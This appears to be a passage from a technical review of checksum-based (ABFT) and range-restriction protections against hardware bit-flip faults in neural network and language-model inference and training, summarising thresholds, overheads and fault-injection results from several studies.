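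ABFT's designers have mostly assumed that ECC is present. Huang and Abraham set aside faults in memories and communication lines because Hamming codes already existed for them. *Towards ABFT for BLIS GEMM* (Smith, van de Geijn and colleagues, 2015), which adds checksums to a matrix library for ordinary processors, assumes that ECC handles errors in the L1 cache and everything below it. Kosaian and Rashmi make a similar assumption for GPUs, as does *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2023). Removing ECC because ABFT is in place would therefore invalidate an assumption behind these designs.

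### One side, two sides or a single number

Many routines use only a one-sided check, which compares the row sums Ce with A(Be). This detects an error and shows which row it is in. A two-sided check also compares the column sums, which shows the column and so locates the wrong entry.

One-sided checks can miss errors that cancel, as Smith and colleagues point out. Suppose a row of B were 6 and −6, and the processor's copy of the matching entry of A was corrupted during the multiplication. One output would rise and its neighbour would fall by the same amount, so the row sum would not change. The column checks would catch both errors. Smith and colleagues use random weights in place of the 1s in e, which makes exact cancellation unlikely.

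The check that takes the least computation compares the sum of all the entries of C with the product of eᵀA and Be. Adding all the entries together also accumulates their rounding errors, which can hide a fault that a row-by-row comparison would reveal. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, first tried the single-sum check on random bfloat16 matrices and caught no sign flips. After switching to row-by-row comparison, Khosla caught 155 of 200.

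A second, position-weighted sum can locate the error from one side. *V-ABFT* describes this version, which also multiplies B by the column (1, 2, …, N). In the example, the weighted check for row 2 is 1×43 + 2×50 = 143. With 47 in place of 43, the plain and weighted sums are both off by 4. Dividing the weighted mismatch by the plain one gives 1, so the error is in column 1. If the 50 had become 54 instead, the plain mismatch would have been 4 and the weighted mismatch 8, giving a ratio of 2 and placing the error in column 2.

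### Why a check costs so little

The product takes MKN multiplications. A one-sided check takes KN additions to form Be, MK multiplications to form A(Be), and MN additions to sum the rows of C. Khosla gives the order of growth as O(MK + KN) for the check, against O(MKN) for the product. Smith and colleagues count every operation in a two-sided check, including the work needed to set the threshold, and get a relative cost of

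(4MN + 5MK + 5KN) / 2MNK

For three dimensions of 4,096, the overhead is 0.17%, but it rises steeply when one dimension is small. When a language model generates one token at a time for one user, it multiplies a single row of activations by each weight matrix, so M = 1 and the overhead is about 250%. Nearly all of that comes from reading and summing the weights, which never change. If the weight sums are stored, a one-sided check on the same product needs 4,096 multiplications and about 8,000 additions, compared with 16.8 million multiplications for the product itself. Using weight sums computed earlier therefore reduces the overhead and also improves coverage.

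Operation counts understate the running time because, as Smith and colleagues note, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. They therefore compute the sums while the library is already copying blocks of the matrices.

### Repairing more than one error

If two entries in different rows and columns are wrong, the checks fail for two rows and two columns, which cross at four entries. Smith and colleagues recompute all four. They distrust repair by subtraction in any case, because it can lose precision. If the 43 in the example became 10^38, the row sum and the mismatch would both round to 10^38. Subtracting the mismatch from the wrong entry would then give 0 instead of 43.

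Wu and colleagues check during the multiplication instead of only at the end. A matrix product is a sum of smaller products, each using a few columns of A and the matching rows of B, and the checksum relation holds after each smaller product is added. Checking after every such step can repair one error per step, rather than one in the whole multiplication.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability*, strengthen the code itself. They attach both a plain and a position-weighted sum to each side. Suppose that all the errors lie in rows 3 and 7. In each damaged column, the two unknown errors x and y then satisfy

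x + y = mismatch in the plain sum

3x + 7y = mismatch in the weighted sum

Two equations determine two unknowns. Shi and colleagues proved that the code repairs any set of errors confined to two rows and two columns, however large the errors are. On an NVIDIA V100, it repaired every error in six kinds of test. Three of these involved two faults that the ordinary checksum could not repair.

The code can also repair the damage from a wrong entry in A or B, which spreads along a whole row or column of C, as long as the fault strikes after the routine has formed the sums. (The paper words this order the other way round, but a sum formed after the fault would include the error.)

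The checksums can detect some wider error patterns but not correct them. If errors add 1, −2 and 1 to the first three entries of one row and subtract the same amounts from the row below, every plain and weighted row check passes. The weighted column checks fail, but by the same amounts for any pair of neighbouring rows, so the decoder cannot locate the errors.

### Extension to convolutions

Image classifiers rely on convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and takes a weighted sum at each position. Some libraries rearrange the convolution into a matrix multiplication, so the 1984 scheme applies as is. Others compute the convolution directly or use faster methods such as Fourier transforms, and software often picks the method automatically. Even with the matrix method, the checksums do not cover the rearrangement.

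*FT-CNN* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by using a property of convolution that holds for every method of computing it. Convolving the sum of two images with a filter gives the same result as convolving each image separately and adding the outputs. The routine can therefore add up all the images in a batch, pixel by pixel, and convolve the total once with each filter. The result must match the sum of that filter's outputs over the batch. The same works for a sum of filters, and a second sum, weighted by position, again locates the error.

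Zhao and colleagues' most compact version convolves the sum of the images with the sum of the filters and compares the result with the sum of all the outputs. Each output is a grid of numbers, and the routine compares every position separately, so it can repair several errors in one output. The routine computes the input sums before the convolution starts, so they include any memory error already present in an image or filter, as in the matrix example, but not one that occurs during the convolution.

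### Telling rounding from faults

The example used whole numbers and so needed no threshold. In floating point, Ce and A(Be) round differently because their additions happen in a different order. Huang and Abraham recommended a small tolerance but left the analysis out of their paper. A later generalisation, *Real-number codes for fault-tolerant matrix operations on processor arrays*, notes that one limit on such codes is that numerical errors can be confused with physical faults.

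Under the classical threshold, a mismatch counts as a fault if it exceeds Ku times a measure of the size of A and of B, where K is the length of the sums and u is the rounding unit, the largest relative error one operation can introduce. Computing a sum of K products involves about K roundings, so its error should stay below roughly Ku times the total magnitude of the terms. The textbook proof of this bound holds only if Ku is at most 0.01.

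Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, worked out Ku for K = 4,096, a typical width for a language model. The last column follows from their values of u:

| Format | u | Ku at K = 4,096 | Longest sum with Ku ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00000012 | 0.0005 | About 84,000 terms |
| float16 | 0.00098 | 4 | 10 terms |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 32 | 1 term |

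In bfloat16 the proof covers nothing longer than a single product. When Ma and colleagues tried the threshold there anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines, so they ran their checksum experiment in float32. (Their u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number. *V-ABFT* uses half of that, which turns 32 into 16 and rescues nothing.)

The table is somewhat misleading about real accelerators, though, because it assumes that the chip rounds to bfloat16 after every addition. Tensor cores and similar units usually multiply 16-bit numbers, add the products in float32, and round to 16 bits once, at the end. *V-ABFT* therefore bases its threshold on the precision of the additions and of the output.

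### Thresholds from the spread of the numbers

Braun, Halder and Wunderlich (2014), in *A-ABFT*, had already developed a way to set thresholds automatically in GPU routines. According to *V-ABFT*, extending this method to a matrix check means bounding the rounding error of each route separately and adding the bounds, which ignores the error that cancels between the routes. *V-ABFT* starts from the difference between the routes instead.

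Both routes add up the same products A_mk × B_kn for a given row m. The mismatch is therefore the sum of these products, each multiplied by the small difference between the two routes' relative rounding errors. The method then splits each matrix entry into its row's average and a deviation from it. Multiplying out gives four terms: average times average, two terms of average times deviation, and deviation times deviation. The first can build up steadily. The other three have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the method adds their variances instead of their largest possible sizes.

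Let row m of A have mean a and standard deviation s, and let row k of B have mean b_k and standard deviation t_k. The threshold is

T = e_max × [ N|a| Σ|b_k| + 2.5 √(N a² Σt_k² + N² s² Σb_k²) + 2.5 s √(N Σt_k²) ]

where each sum runs over k. The 2.5 corresponds to about 99% coverage if the deviations follow a normal distribution. Computing exact standard deviations would slow the routine, so it uses an upper bound instead:

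variance ≤ (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum)

A single pass over each row gives all three numbers. The remaining factor, e_max, is the largest relative mismatch seen on healthy hardware. Engineers measure it once for each type of chip, over 100,000 trials, and add a 20% margin. For 16-bit formats it is about two rounding units, or 0.008 in bfloat16, regardless of how long the sums are.

On bfloat16 matrices, the resulting thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding mismatch, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for A-ABFT. Large errors can still go undetected. If the matrices have entries with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and K and N are both 4,096, only the last term of the threshold remains, and T is 0.008 × 2.5 × 4,096, or about 82. A typical entry of the product has a magnitude of about 64, so it could double without triggering the check. The shortcut for the variance raises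 the threshold roughly twelvefold, to about 1,000, because the extremes of 4,096 normally distributed numbers lie about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean.

*V-ABFT*'s tests on such matrices fit this estimate. Flipping the exponent bit worth 4 multiplies or divides a number by 16, and the check caught none of these flips. It caught 96.41% of flips in the bit worth 8 and all flips in the bit worth 16.

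Much of the lost sensitivity comes from the final rounding to 16 bits. A routine that checks the sums while they are still in float32 can use an e_max of about 10^-6, which makes the check around 1,000 times more sensitive. This requires changes inside the multiplication routine, because a check added afterwards can use only the rounded output.

ECC also repairs small errors that the checksum misses because they fall below its threshold, even when the weight sums are stored. In the example above, a flip that changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.75 typically shifts each row sum by about 0.25, far below the threshold of 82.

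*V-ABFT* raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, or in 5,379 multiplications inside GPT-2, an early language model. With zero in 100,000, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters performs more than 200 weight multiplications per token, so false alarms could come about every 150 tokens. Each would only require repeating a multiplication, but a fleet operator would want a tighter bound on the rate. Khosla aims for one false alarm per million multiplications by measuring about 80 million mismatches on healthy hardware and extrapolating to the rare large ones. The resulting threshold applies to one GPU model and one matrix shape.

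### Integer arithmetic

Integer addition does not round, so the two routes agree exactly and any mismatch indicates a fault. Huang and Abraham showed that large sums do not need wider storage, because the routine can keep only the remainder after division by a power of two. In 8 bits, for instance, 200 + 100 becomes 44 by both routes.

In a network with 8-bit integer weights and activations, a check on each multiplication can therefore catch even an error of 1 in a single entry. Khosla observes that designers of accelerators for such networks set thresholds for a different reason, to avoid spending time on repairs the network does not need. The arithmetic is no longer exact once the network converts the integer results back to floating point.

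### Steps outside the relation

The algebra depends on linearity, but a neural network needs nonlinear steps between its multiplications. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with 0. The inputs 3 and −3 sum to 0, but their outputs, 3 and 0, sum to 3, so the sum of the inputs can't be used to check the sum of the outputs. The algebra also fails for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Kosaian and Rashmi report that designs using ABFT for the linear layers generally run the nonlinear steps twice.

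Control faults can bypass the check in several ways. The chip may skip the comparison. It may fetch the wrong block of weights and use it for both the product and the checksums, so the checksum relation still holds. Or it may write a correct, checked result to the wrong address. Kosaian and Rashmi assume that the control logic has its own protection, and circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues suggest that the check's effectiveness depends heavily on that assumption.

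Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, contains two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, fuses all three operations into one routine and never writes the intermediate scores to main memory, so a wrapper around the ordinary matrix routine cannot check these multiplications. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) left them out of their tests for this reason in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*. Protecting them requires a purpose-built routine, and *V-ABFT* cites one, ATTNChecker (2025), designed for training language models.

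## Fault-injection tests of hardening inside the network

A limit on the size of a layer's output works whichever operation produced it, so it can cover the nonlinear steps that checksums leave out. But there is no algebraic guarantee that the network still gives correct answers after a value is clipped, so researchers test this by injecting faults. They corrupt values on purpose and compare the output with that of a fault-free run.

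Fault injection measures the probability of a wrong answer once a fault has reached the program. To estimate how many wrong answers a machine will give in a year, an engineer has to multiply that probability by the rate at which such faults occur, which injection can't measure.

### How Ranger limits the range of values

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, the best-known method of this kind, designed for image networks. Ranger relies on most operations in a network being monotonic, so that a larger input error produces a larger output error. A fault that changes the final answer has therefore usually caused a large deviation at the start. Reducing that deviation early is like moving the bit flip from a high-order bit to a low-order one, where the network tolerates it.

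Before deployment, the engineer runs about a fifth of the training data through the network and records the range of values that each activation function produces. This took about an hour for VGG16, the largest network tested. A script then adds an operation after each activation function to replace any value outside the range with the nearest limit.

Ranger applies the same limits to pooling and reshaping steps that follow an activation function, because these steps cannot raise the maximum. Suppose one activation function outputs at most 10, the next outputs at most 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026. A limit on the pooling step reduces the faulty value to 10 before the next convolution. Without that limit, the error passes through the convolution, and the next activation function's limit reduces it only to 1,000.

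Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on eight networks. In the six image classifiers, a single bit flip changed the label in 14.92% of runs without Ranger and 0.44% with it. In the two networks that steer cars, the rate of wrong steering angles fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in one and from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other, called Dave. Dave computes its angle with an arctangent, which can turn a small remaining error into a large one. In one run, a fault changed an angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger restored it to 156.91°.

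None of the networks lost accuracy in fault-free use. Chen and colleagues quote an overhead of 0.53%, which is the increase in floating-point operations from clipping, but the average running time rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. Tighter limits give more protection but reduce accuracy when there are no faults. In a retrained version of Dave, limits that covered 99.9% of the recorded values cut the rate of steering errors above 120° from 2.23% to 0.27%, but raised the average error without faults from 2.65° to 2.88°.

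The tests assumed that ECC or parity already protected the main memory, caches and registers, and that the control logic never failed. They left out faults that crash the program and faults in the last layer, where clipping does not help. The networks also used fixed-point numbers, in which no single bit flip can produce a value as large as 10^38. The 2020 results therefore support adding Ranger to a chip that has ECC, but they are not evidence that Ranger can replace ECC.

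The missing fault rate matters because it determines whether a given chip needs Ranger or something stronger. Chen and colleagues cite ISO 26262, a car safety standard that allows ten failures per billion hours of operation. At the failure rates measured in these tests, an unprotected classifier would meet that limit only if fewer than about 67 faults per billion hours reached its arithmetic. A classifier with Ranger could tolerate about 2,270.

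### Ranger's comparison with checksums

Chen and colleagues compared Ranger with earlier protections, and the checksum method came out badly:

| Method | Share of SDCs prevented or detected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a vote | 100% | 200% |
| Detector for unusually large values | 99.5% | 74.48% |
| Ranger | 97.05% | 0.53% |
| Selective duplication | About 60% | 30% |
| ABFT for convolutions | 29.98% | Under 8% |

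The ABFT figure of 29.98% is an estimate. According to a footnote, Zhao and colleagues had injected faults only into the convolution layers, so Chen and colleagues estimated the overall coverage from the share of faults that fall in those layers. The estimate therefore assumes that the checksums catch no faults outside convolutions, and it depends on how the injection tool distributes faults. The tool corrupts the outputs of operations, and it counts a convolution output, which can take thousands of multiplications, as one value, just like a ReLU output, which takes a single comparison. Faults in real arithmetic units should occur in proportion to the amount of computation, which would put far more of them in convolutions, so the estimate is probably much too low for such faults.

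The two methods also have different criteria for success. Ranger succeeds if the predicted label is unchanged, even though the values inside the network are still wrong, while a checksum that corrects an error restores the original value to within rounding error.

Selective duplication requires less computation than running the whole network twice. Engineers first inject faults to find the feature maps (the outputs of single filters) whose corruption most often changes the answer. The network then computes only those maps twice and compares the copies. In the table, this method appears to offer less protection for its overhead than Ranger, but comparing the copies detects errors of any size, including those that stay within the normal range.

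### Faults in stored weights

Not every device has ECC on all its memory, and ECC generally can't correct several flips in one word. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore tested range restriction against memory faults. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Theirs starts from the chance that a fault of a given type leads to a loss:

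P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

The risk is the sum of these chances over all fault types, each weighted by the severity of the outcome. Geissler and colleagues measured detection, mitigation and severity. They treated P(failure), the chance that a fault occurs, as a fixed property of the hardware that no check inside the network can change.

The detection experiments flipped single random bits in the 32-bit weights of three image classifiers. About 2% of the flips turned a correct label into a wrong one, and at least 99.5% of those harmful flips hit the top exponent bit. Such a flip makes the weight enormous, which nearly always pushes some later value out of range. The range check detected about 99% or more of the harmful faults in both weights and activations.

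How well mitigation worked depended on the value substituted for an outlier. Ranger uses the nearest limit, and a variant called Clipper uses zero. A bad weight corrupts a whole feature map, so Ranger can leave the map full of maximum values, while Clipper sets them to zero. RangeGuard avoids this problem by replacing the weight before the network uses it. With ten flips in the sign or exponent bits of the weights, the unprotected networks misclassified at least half of the images they had previously classified correctly. Clipper reduced that share to about 1%, and Ranger did much worse, especially on VGG-16 and AlexNet. Chen and colleagues had rejected zero as a substitute because it gave wrong answers on VGG-16 for three of five inputs, but five inputs are too few to show which substitute is better.

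Some faults produced infinity or "not a number" (NaN), and Geissler and colleagues counted these runs as detected unrecoverable errors. They assume that the system can then rerun the network or fall back on something else, such as an emergency stop, which may be safe but interrupts driving. With ten weight flips, about 22% of runs on VGG-16 and 26% on AlexNet still ended in such errors under range restriction.

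The severity test used traffic-camera images. An error counted as dangerous if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example by labelling a pedestrian as background. Range restriction reduced dangerous errors about as much as harmless ones.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's weight scaling method also targets memory faults. It multiplies weights before storage and divides them afterwards. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5 and the 8-bit format holds numbers up to about 1.98, the software can multiply the whole layer by 3.94 before storing it. A flip in a bit worth 1 still changes the stored number by 1, but the division reduces the error to about 0.25.

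The accuracy of a 16-bit floating-point ResNet50 fell from 76.15% without faults to 59.87% when one bit in a thousand flipped, even with the top exponent bit exempt from flips. Dividing every weight also takes time. Dividing once at the network's output is faster, but the rounding lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points even without faults.

### Faults in weights and faults in instructions

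All of these tests corrupted numbers inside the network's own software. Esposito and colleagues, at the Polytechnic University of Turin, checked whether conclusions about a hardening method still hold when faults are injected at a lower level. They used LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, two larger networks that classify everyday images.

Each network was hardened with Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper in turn. Swap ReLU6 caps every layer's activations at 6, whatever the layer's normal range. Adaptive Clipper includes fine-tuning, which lets the weights adjust to the bounds.

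The application-level tests flipped bits in the weights or in the outputs of layers. The instruction-level tests altered the GPU's machine code so that one bit was permanently stuck at 0 or 1, either in a register or at the input or output of an arithmetic unit. These tests injected 10,496 register faults and 1,536 arithmetic faults, which took about 96 hours on one GPU. The application-level tests took about 3 hours on a small cluster. This difference helps explain why most researchers keep to application-level tests.

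No weight fault crashed the program, but register faults crashed or hung it in up to 47.5% of cases on MobileNetV2, mostly through illegal memory accesses, which clipping can't prevent. Faults also changed the predicted class more often in the instruction-level tests (up to 31%) than in the weight tests (at most 10%).

For a fair comparison of accuracy, Esposito and colleagues counted how often each stuck bit actually altered a value, then flipped bits at matching rates in the application-level tests. These are the accuracies, in percent, at the higher of two rates:

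| Network | Where the faults are | No hardening | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Weights | 66.56 | 72.45 | 81.63 | 69.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layer outputs | 67.36 | 51.28 | 58.66 | 68.08 |
| MobileNetV2 | Arithmetic units | 34.32 | 49.11 | 60.63 | 68.47 |
| ResNet18 | Weights | 30.66 | 41.26 | 30.64 | 43.92 |
| ResNet18 | Layer outputs | 73.99 | 75.96 | 70.97 | 80.37 |
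| ResNet18 | Arithmetic units | 67.27 | 50.35 | 71.70 | 42.53 |

On MobileNetV2, Swap ReLU6 is best against weight faults and Ranger is best against arithmetic faults. Ranger is also best against faults in layer outputs, so part of the difference seems to depend on whether faults affect stored weights or computed values. Esposito and colleagues attribute such changes in ranking to the level at which faults are injected, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the layer-output test is at the application level.

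The ResNet18 results support their view more clearly. Ranger is the best method in both application-level tests but the worst against arithmetic faults, where it leaves the network about 25 percentage points less accurate than it is without hardening. LeNet5 shows no such reversal, and Adaptive Clipper is the best method in all three tests.

Hardening hurt ResNet18 in other ways too. Swap ReLU6 lowered its fault-free accuracy from 88.14% to 72.80%. With register faults, the unhardened network scored 87.08% and the best hardened one 81.62%. These two scores come only from the lower fault rate, because register faults at the higher rate crashed the GPU before it could produce an answer. Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper also raised ResNet18's rate of crashes and hangs by about 10 and 11 percentage points.

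The study is better evidence that the methods' rankings change than that any particular method is the right choice. In its discussion of the MobileNetV2 results, Adaptive Clipper is better against instruction-level faults and Swap ReLU6 is better against weight faults, but in its conclusion the two are reversed. It also gives two different fault-free accuracies for the same hardened versions of MobileNetV2. An engineer choosing a method would have to repeat the tests on their own network and chip, preferably at the instruction level.

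### Language models

A language model feeds each token it writes back into its input, so one error can affect the rest of the answer. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of errors with over 13 million fault injections. They imitated computing faults by flipping one or two bits in a layer's output. For memory faults, they flipped two bits in one weight because they assumed ECC would correct a single flip.

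Task scores fell by 2.28% on average relative to fault-free runs, and by 13.09% in the worst case. Memory faults did more harm than computing faults, and faults affected text-writing tasks more than multiple-choice questions. Models that reasoned step by step could sometimes recover from a corrupted token. Sun and colleagues also found that text quality could decline noticeably while accuracy scores stayed high, so the average understates the damage.

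SEC-DED would usually halt the job after a double flip, so the memory results apply better to machines without it than to a data-centre GPU. Language models also run on machines without SEC-DED. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues point to old or resource-constrained hardware, which often lacks error correction. On such hardware, hardening inside the network may be the only protection the owner can add.

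Ranger transfers poorly to language models because it needs representative data to set its limits, and a model's owner may not know what users will ask. When Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, set the limits for a question-answering task using other datasets, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09 to 1.81% even with no faults injected. A single bit flip in an unprotected model made 0.92 to 3.03% of answers wrong. Since bad limits affect every session and faults are rare, a carelessly tuned range check could easily do more harm than the faults. Even with the right data, recording the limits took up to 217.5 hours on an A100.

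FT2 is also range restriction, with no checksums, but it sets new limits for each request:

1. From the model's design, the engineer picks out the critical layers. A layer is critical if no activation function or scaling step comes between it and the next matrix multiplication, because nothing would then shrink a huge value.
2. While the model generates the first token, the software records the smallest and largest outputs of each critical layer.
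3. It doubles these limits, since one token gives too small a sample. Without this margin, clipping damaged normal values and made the error rate worse than no protection.
4. For every later token, it clips outliers to the limits and replaces NaN with 0.

Replacing a NaN with zero is harmless because each block of a language model adds its result to its input, so the earlier information is kept. Replacing outliers with zero would be harmful, since these models normally produce a few very large values that matter.

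Across seven models and three datasets, FT2 reduced SDCs by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time. Sun and colleagues counted an answer as an SDC only if its meaning was wrong, which is more lenient than comparing tokens. They too assumed ECC on memory, caches and registers, and injected faults only into the outputs of matrix multiplications. They suggest adding duplication for applications that can't accept any SDCs.

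For the first token, FT2 replaces NaN values but does not check ranges. Sun and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the first token took less than 9% of the running time in their tests and that faults during it rarely spoiled the answer. Huang and colleagues concluded instead that the first-token stage is particularly vulnerable. The first token's share of the running time depends on the workload and would be higher for a long prompt with a short answer.

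Huang and colleagues' remedy is a form of selective duplication. After the model has processed the prompt and produced its first token, it processes only the last input token again, reusing the stored intermediate values for the rest, and compares the two results. This covered 82.20% of faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Reusing the stored values makes the second run quick, but if those values are wrong, both runs may produce the same wrong token.

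### Faults during training

During training, a wrong value can enter the weights and stay there. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes gradients, which indicate how the weights should change. An optimiser then updates the weights. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU.

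Only faults in exponent bits measurably affected the loss, the model's average prediction error. The effects of most faults in the forward pass faded, but faults in the backward pass did lasting harm. Gradient clipping prevented the worst of this harm. When the gradient's overall size exceeds a limit τ, clipping shrinks the whole gradient by multiplying it by τ divided by that size. But if a fault makes the size infinite, the factor is 0 and the step discards every gradient. In a distributed job, that could include gradients computed by thousands of healthy GPUs.

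Their detector tracks *R*, the typical size of the weight changes in whichever part of the model is changing most. It raises an alarm when

|change in R since the last step| > μ / (α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change early in training, ΔG is the increase in the gradient's size and α sets the sensitivity. An infinite or undefined gradient also triggers it. The software then repeats the step with the same data and weights. Final losses after 10,000 steps, where lower is better, were:

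| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, with recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The unprotected runs ended at a point that healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Detection slowed training by about 1% or less. The recovery is impressive, but Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about every 100 steps, far more often than faults are reported on real clusters, and targeted the bits and operations where faults did the most damage. They also turned off fault injection during the repeated step, whereas a GPU with a lasting defect might well fail again.

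In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested the method against different faults on six GPUs, flipping four random bits in each of 10 or 100,000 values at a time. The method's overhead was 11 to 12%. With 10 corrupted values, it removed only about two-fifths of the damage to the final loss. With 100,000, it kept training stable where unprotected runs broke down, and the final loss was only about 0.005 above normal.

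The weaker result with few corrupted values fits what Xia and colleagues found about where errors persist. Attention compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to decide which earlier tokens matter. Faults in this comparison barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Faults in most other forward computations caused bigger spikes in the loss that later faded. A detector that responds only to large spikes will therefore miss the attention faults.

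TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares compact fingerprints of the results. Elsewhere in the forward pass, it measures how much the size of the signal changes across selected layers and flags any GPU whose change differs too much from the others'. If either check fails, the system repeats the step.

For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2^15, which scales all the gradients by the same factor, then divides the gradients by 2^15 before the update. A gradient of 2^−20 has the exponent code 107. The bit worth 16 in that code is 0, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the code is 122 and the same bit is 1, so flipping it makes the gradient smaller instead. Scaling can't prevent flips of the top exponent bit from making gradients larger in this way, because that bit stays 0 in any number below 2.

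With TrainSDC, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of a fault-free run in every test, with an overhead of 1.65% on a Llama model and 6.76% on a Qwen model. The alarms detected only 43% and 41% of forward faults when 10 values were corrupt. In that test, the scaling alone removed at least 95% of the damage. As in the earlier study, the repeated steps had no injected faults.

Full duplication is a demanding standard for these partial methods, because its overhead in training can be well below 100%. Park, Kim and colleagues' *SpareTrain* executes every operation twice with an overhead of 3 to 14% on up to 32 GPUs. It uses idle GPU time and takes advantage of the second computation of intermediate values that many training systems already do to save memory. An operator who can accept a few percent of overhead doesn't have to guess which computations matter. Duplication still needs sound memory,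 since two runs that read the same corrupted weight will produce the same wrong result.

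## Fault-injection tests of checksums in language models

Checksums need far less computation than running everything twice, but in bfloat16 they can detect only errors larger than ordinary rounding errors. How well they protect a language model therefore depends on how large the errors caused by faults are and whether the small errors that checksums miss are harmful.

### A threshold measured on healthy hardware

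In October 2026, Khosla tested the one-sided row check on random 4,096-by-4,096 bfloat16 matrices, using an NVIDIA T4, an older data-centre GPU. Khosla set the threshold using about 80 million row mismatches measured on healthy hardware. Limiting false alarms to one per million multiplications means that only about one row in 4 billion can exceed the threshold, which is too rare to observe in 80 million samples. Khosla therefore fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest 1% of mismatches and extrapolated to that rate. Fitting the largest 0.1% instead raised the threshold by only 6%.

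Khosla then flipped bits in the finished product. These are the shares of trials in which the check detected the error, with 200 trials for each entry:

| Bits flipped | One flip | Two flips | Four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, four highest bits | 83% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Exponent, four lowest bits | 69% | 89.5% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Mantissa, four highest bits | 5% | 8.5% | 12% |
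| Mantissa, three lowest bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The check caught 304 of 400 single exponent flips (76%) and none of the 600 errors in the low mantissa bits. The detection rate for exponent flips fell short of the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting data.

Many of the missed exponent flips make a number smaller. In these matrices, a typical entry of the product has a magnitude of about 21, and the detection threshold is a mismatch of about 13 in a row sum. The top exponent bit is 1 for any entry with a magnitude of at least 2, so flipping it reduces the entry to almost zero and changes the row sum by about the entry's original magnitude. The check usually detects this for an entry of 21, but for an entry of 10 the change is below the threshold. A flip in one of the three lowest mantissa bits changes an entry by at most 1/32 of its size, which is far too little to detect.

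As the length of the sums, K, rose from 512 to 8,192, the check caught between 73% and 81% of single sign flips, with no trend. Khosla had expected longer sums to make errors harder to detect, but the rounding mismatch and the typical entry both grow with the square root of K, so the ratio between them stays the same.

All of these flips hit the output matrix after the multiplication had finished. Khosla didn't corrupt the input matrices, the running sums inside the tensor cores or the control logic, and didn't use a real model's weights. The 76% therefore measures the threshold's sensitivity, not the share of real hardware faults that a checksum would catch.

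A bug in Khosla's analysis code counted some of the largest errors as undetected. Some exponent flips produced a mismatch that was not a finite number, and the code's plain comparison with the threshold returned false. A check has to treat every non-finite mismatch as a fault.

### A simpler limit on each output

If checksums mostly catch values that have become very large, a direct limit on size might do nearly as well. In their study of Cauchy–Schwarz bounds, Altenbernd and colleagues tested a limit that follows from the matrices themselves and so needs no sample data, unlike Ranger's. Each entry of a product combines a row a of one matrix with a column b of the other, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

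|entry| ≤ ‖a‖ × ‖b‖

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared elements. To save storage, the check applies a single limit to the whole product, based on the largest row norm and the largest column norm.

The limit is loose. If a and b each hold 4,096 random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both norms are about 64 and the limit is about 4,096, while a typical entry is about 64. The check also can't detect an entry that shrinks or changes sign.

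Altenbernd and colleagues compared a simple limit with *V-ABFT*'s checksums in four language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, all in bfloat16. In each run, they flipped the same bit position in 1, 2, 64 or 256 outputs of one layer, all within a 64-by-64 tile. They counted a silent data corruption (SDC) whenever the generated tokens differed from those of a fault-free run. The simple limit achieved 99% of the checksums' detection rate on average and cut the added checking time by 87%. Neither method raised a false alarm.

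The 99% is a relative figure, since both methods missed nearly the same share of SDCs. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that V-ABFT's thresholds may be about as loose in practice, and a calculation for the random matrices above supports this. V-ABFT's threshold for those matrices is roughly 1,000. A single exponent flip that enlarges a typical entry of 64 multiplies it by 4, 256, 65,536 or more. The smallest increase gives 256, which is below both thresholds, and the next gives 16,384, which is above both, so the two methods catch the same flips in such an entry.

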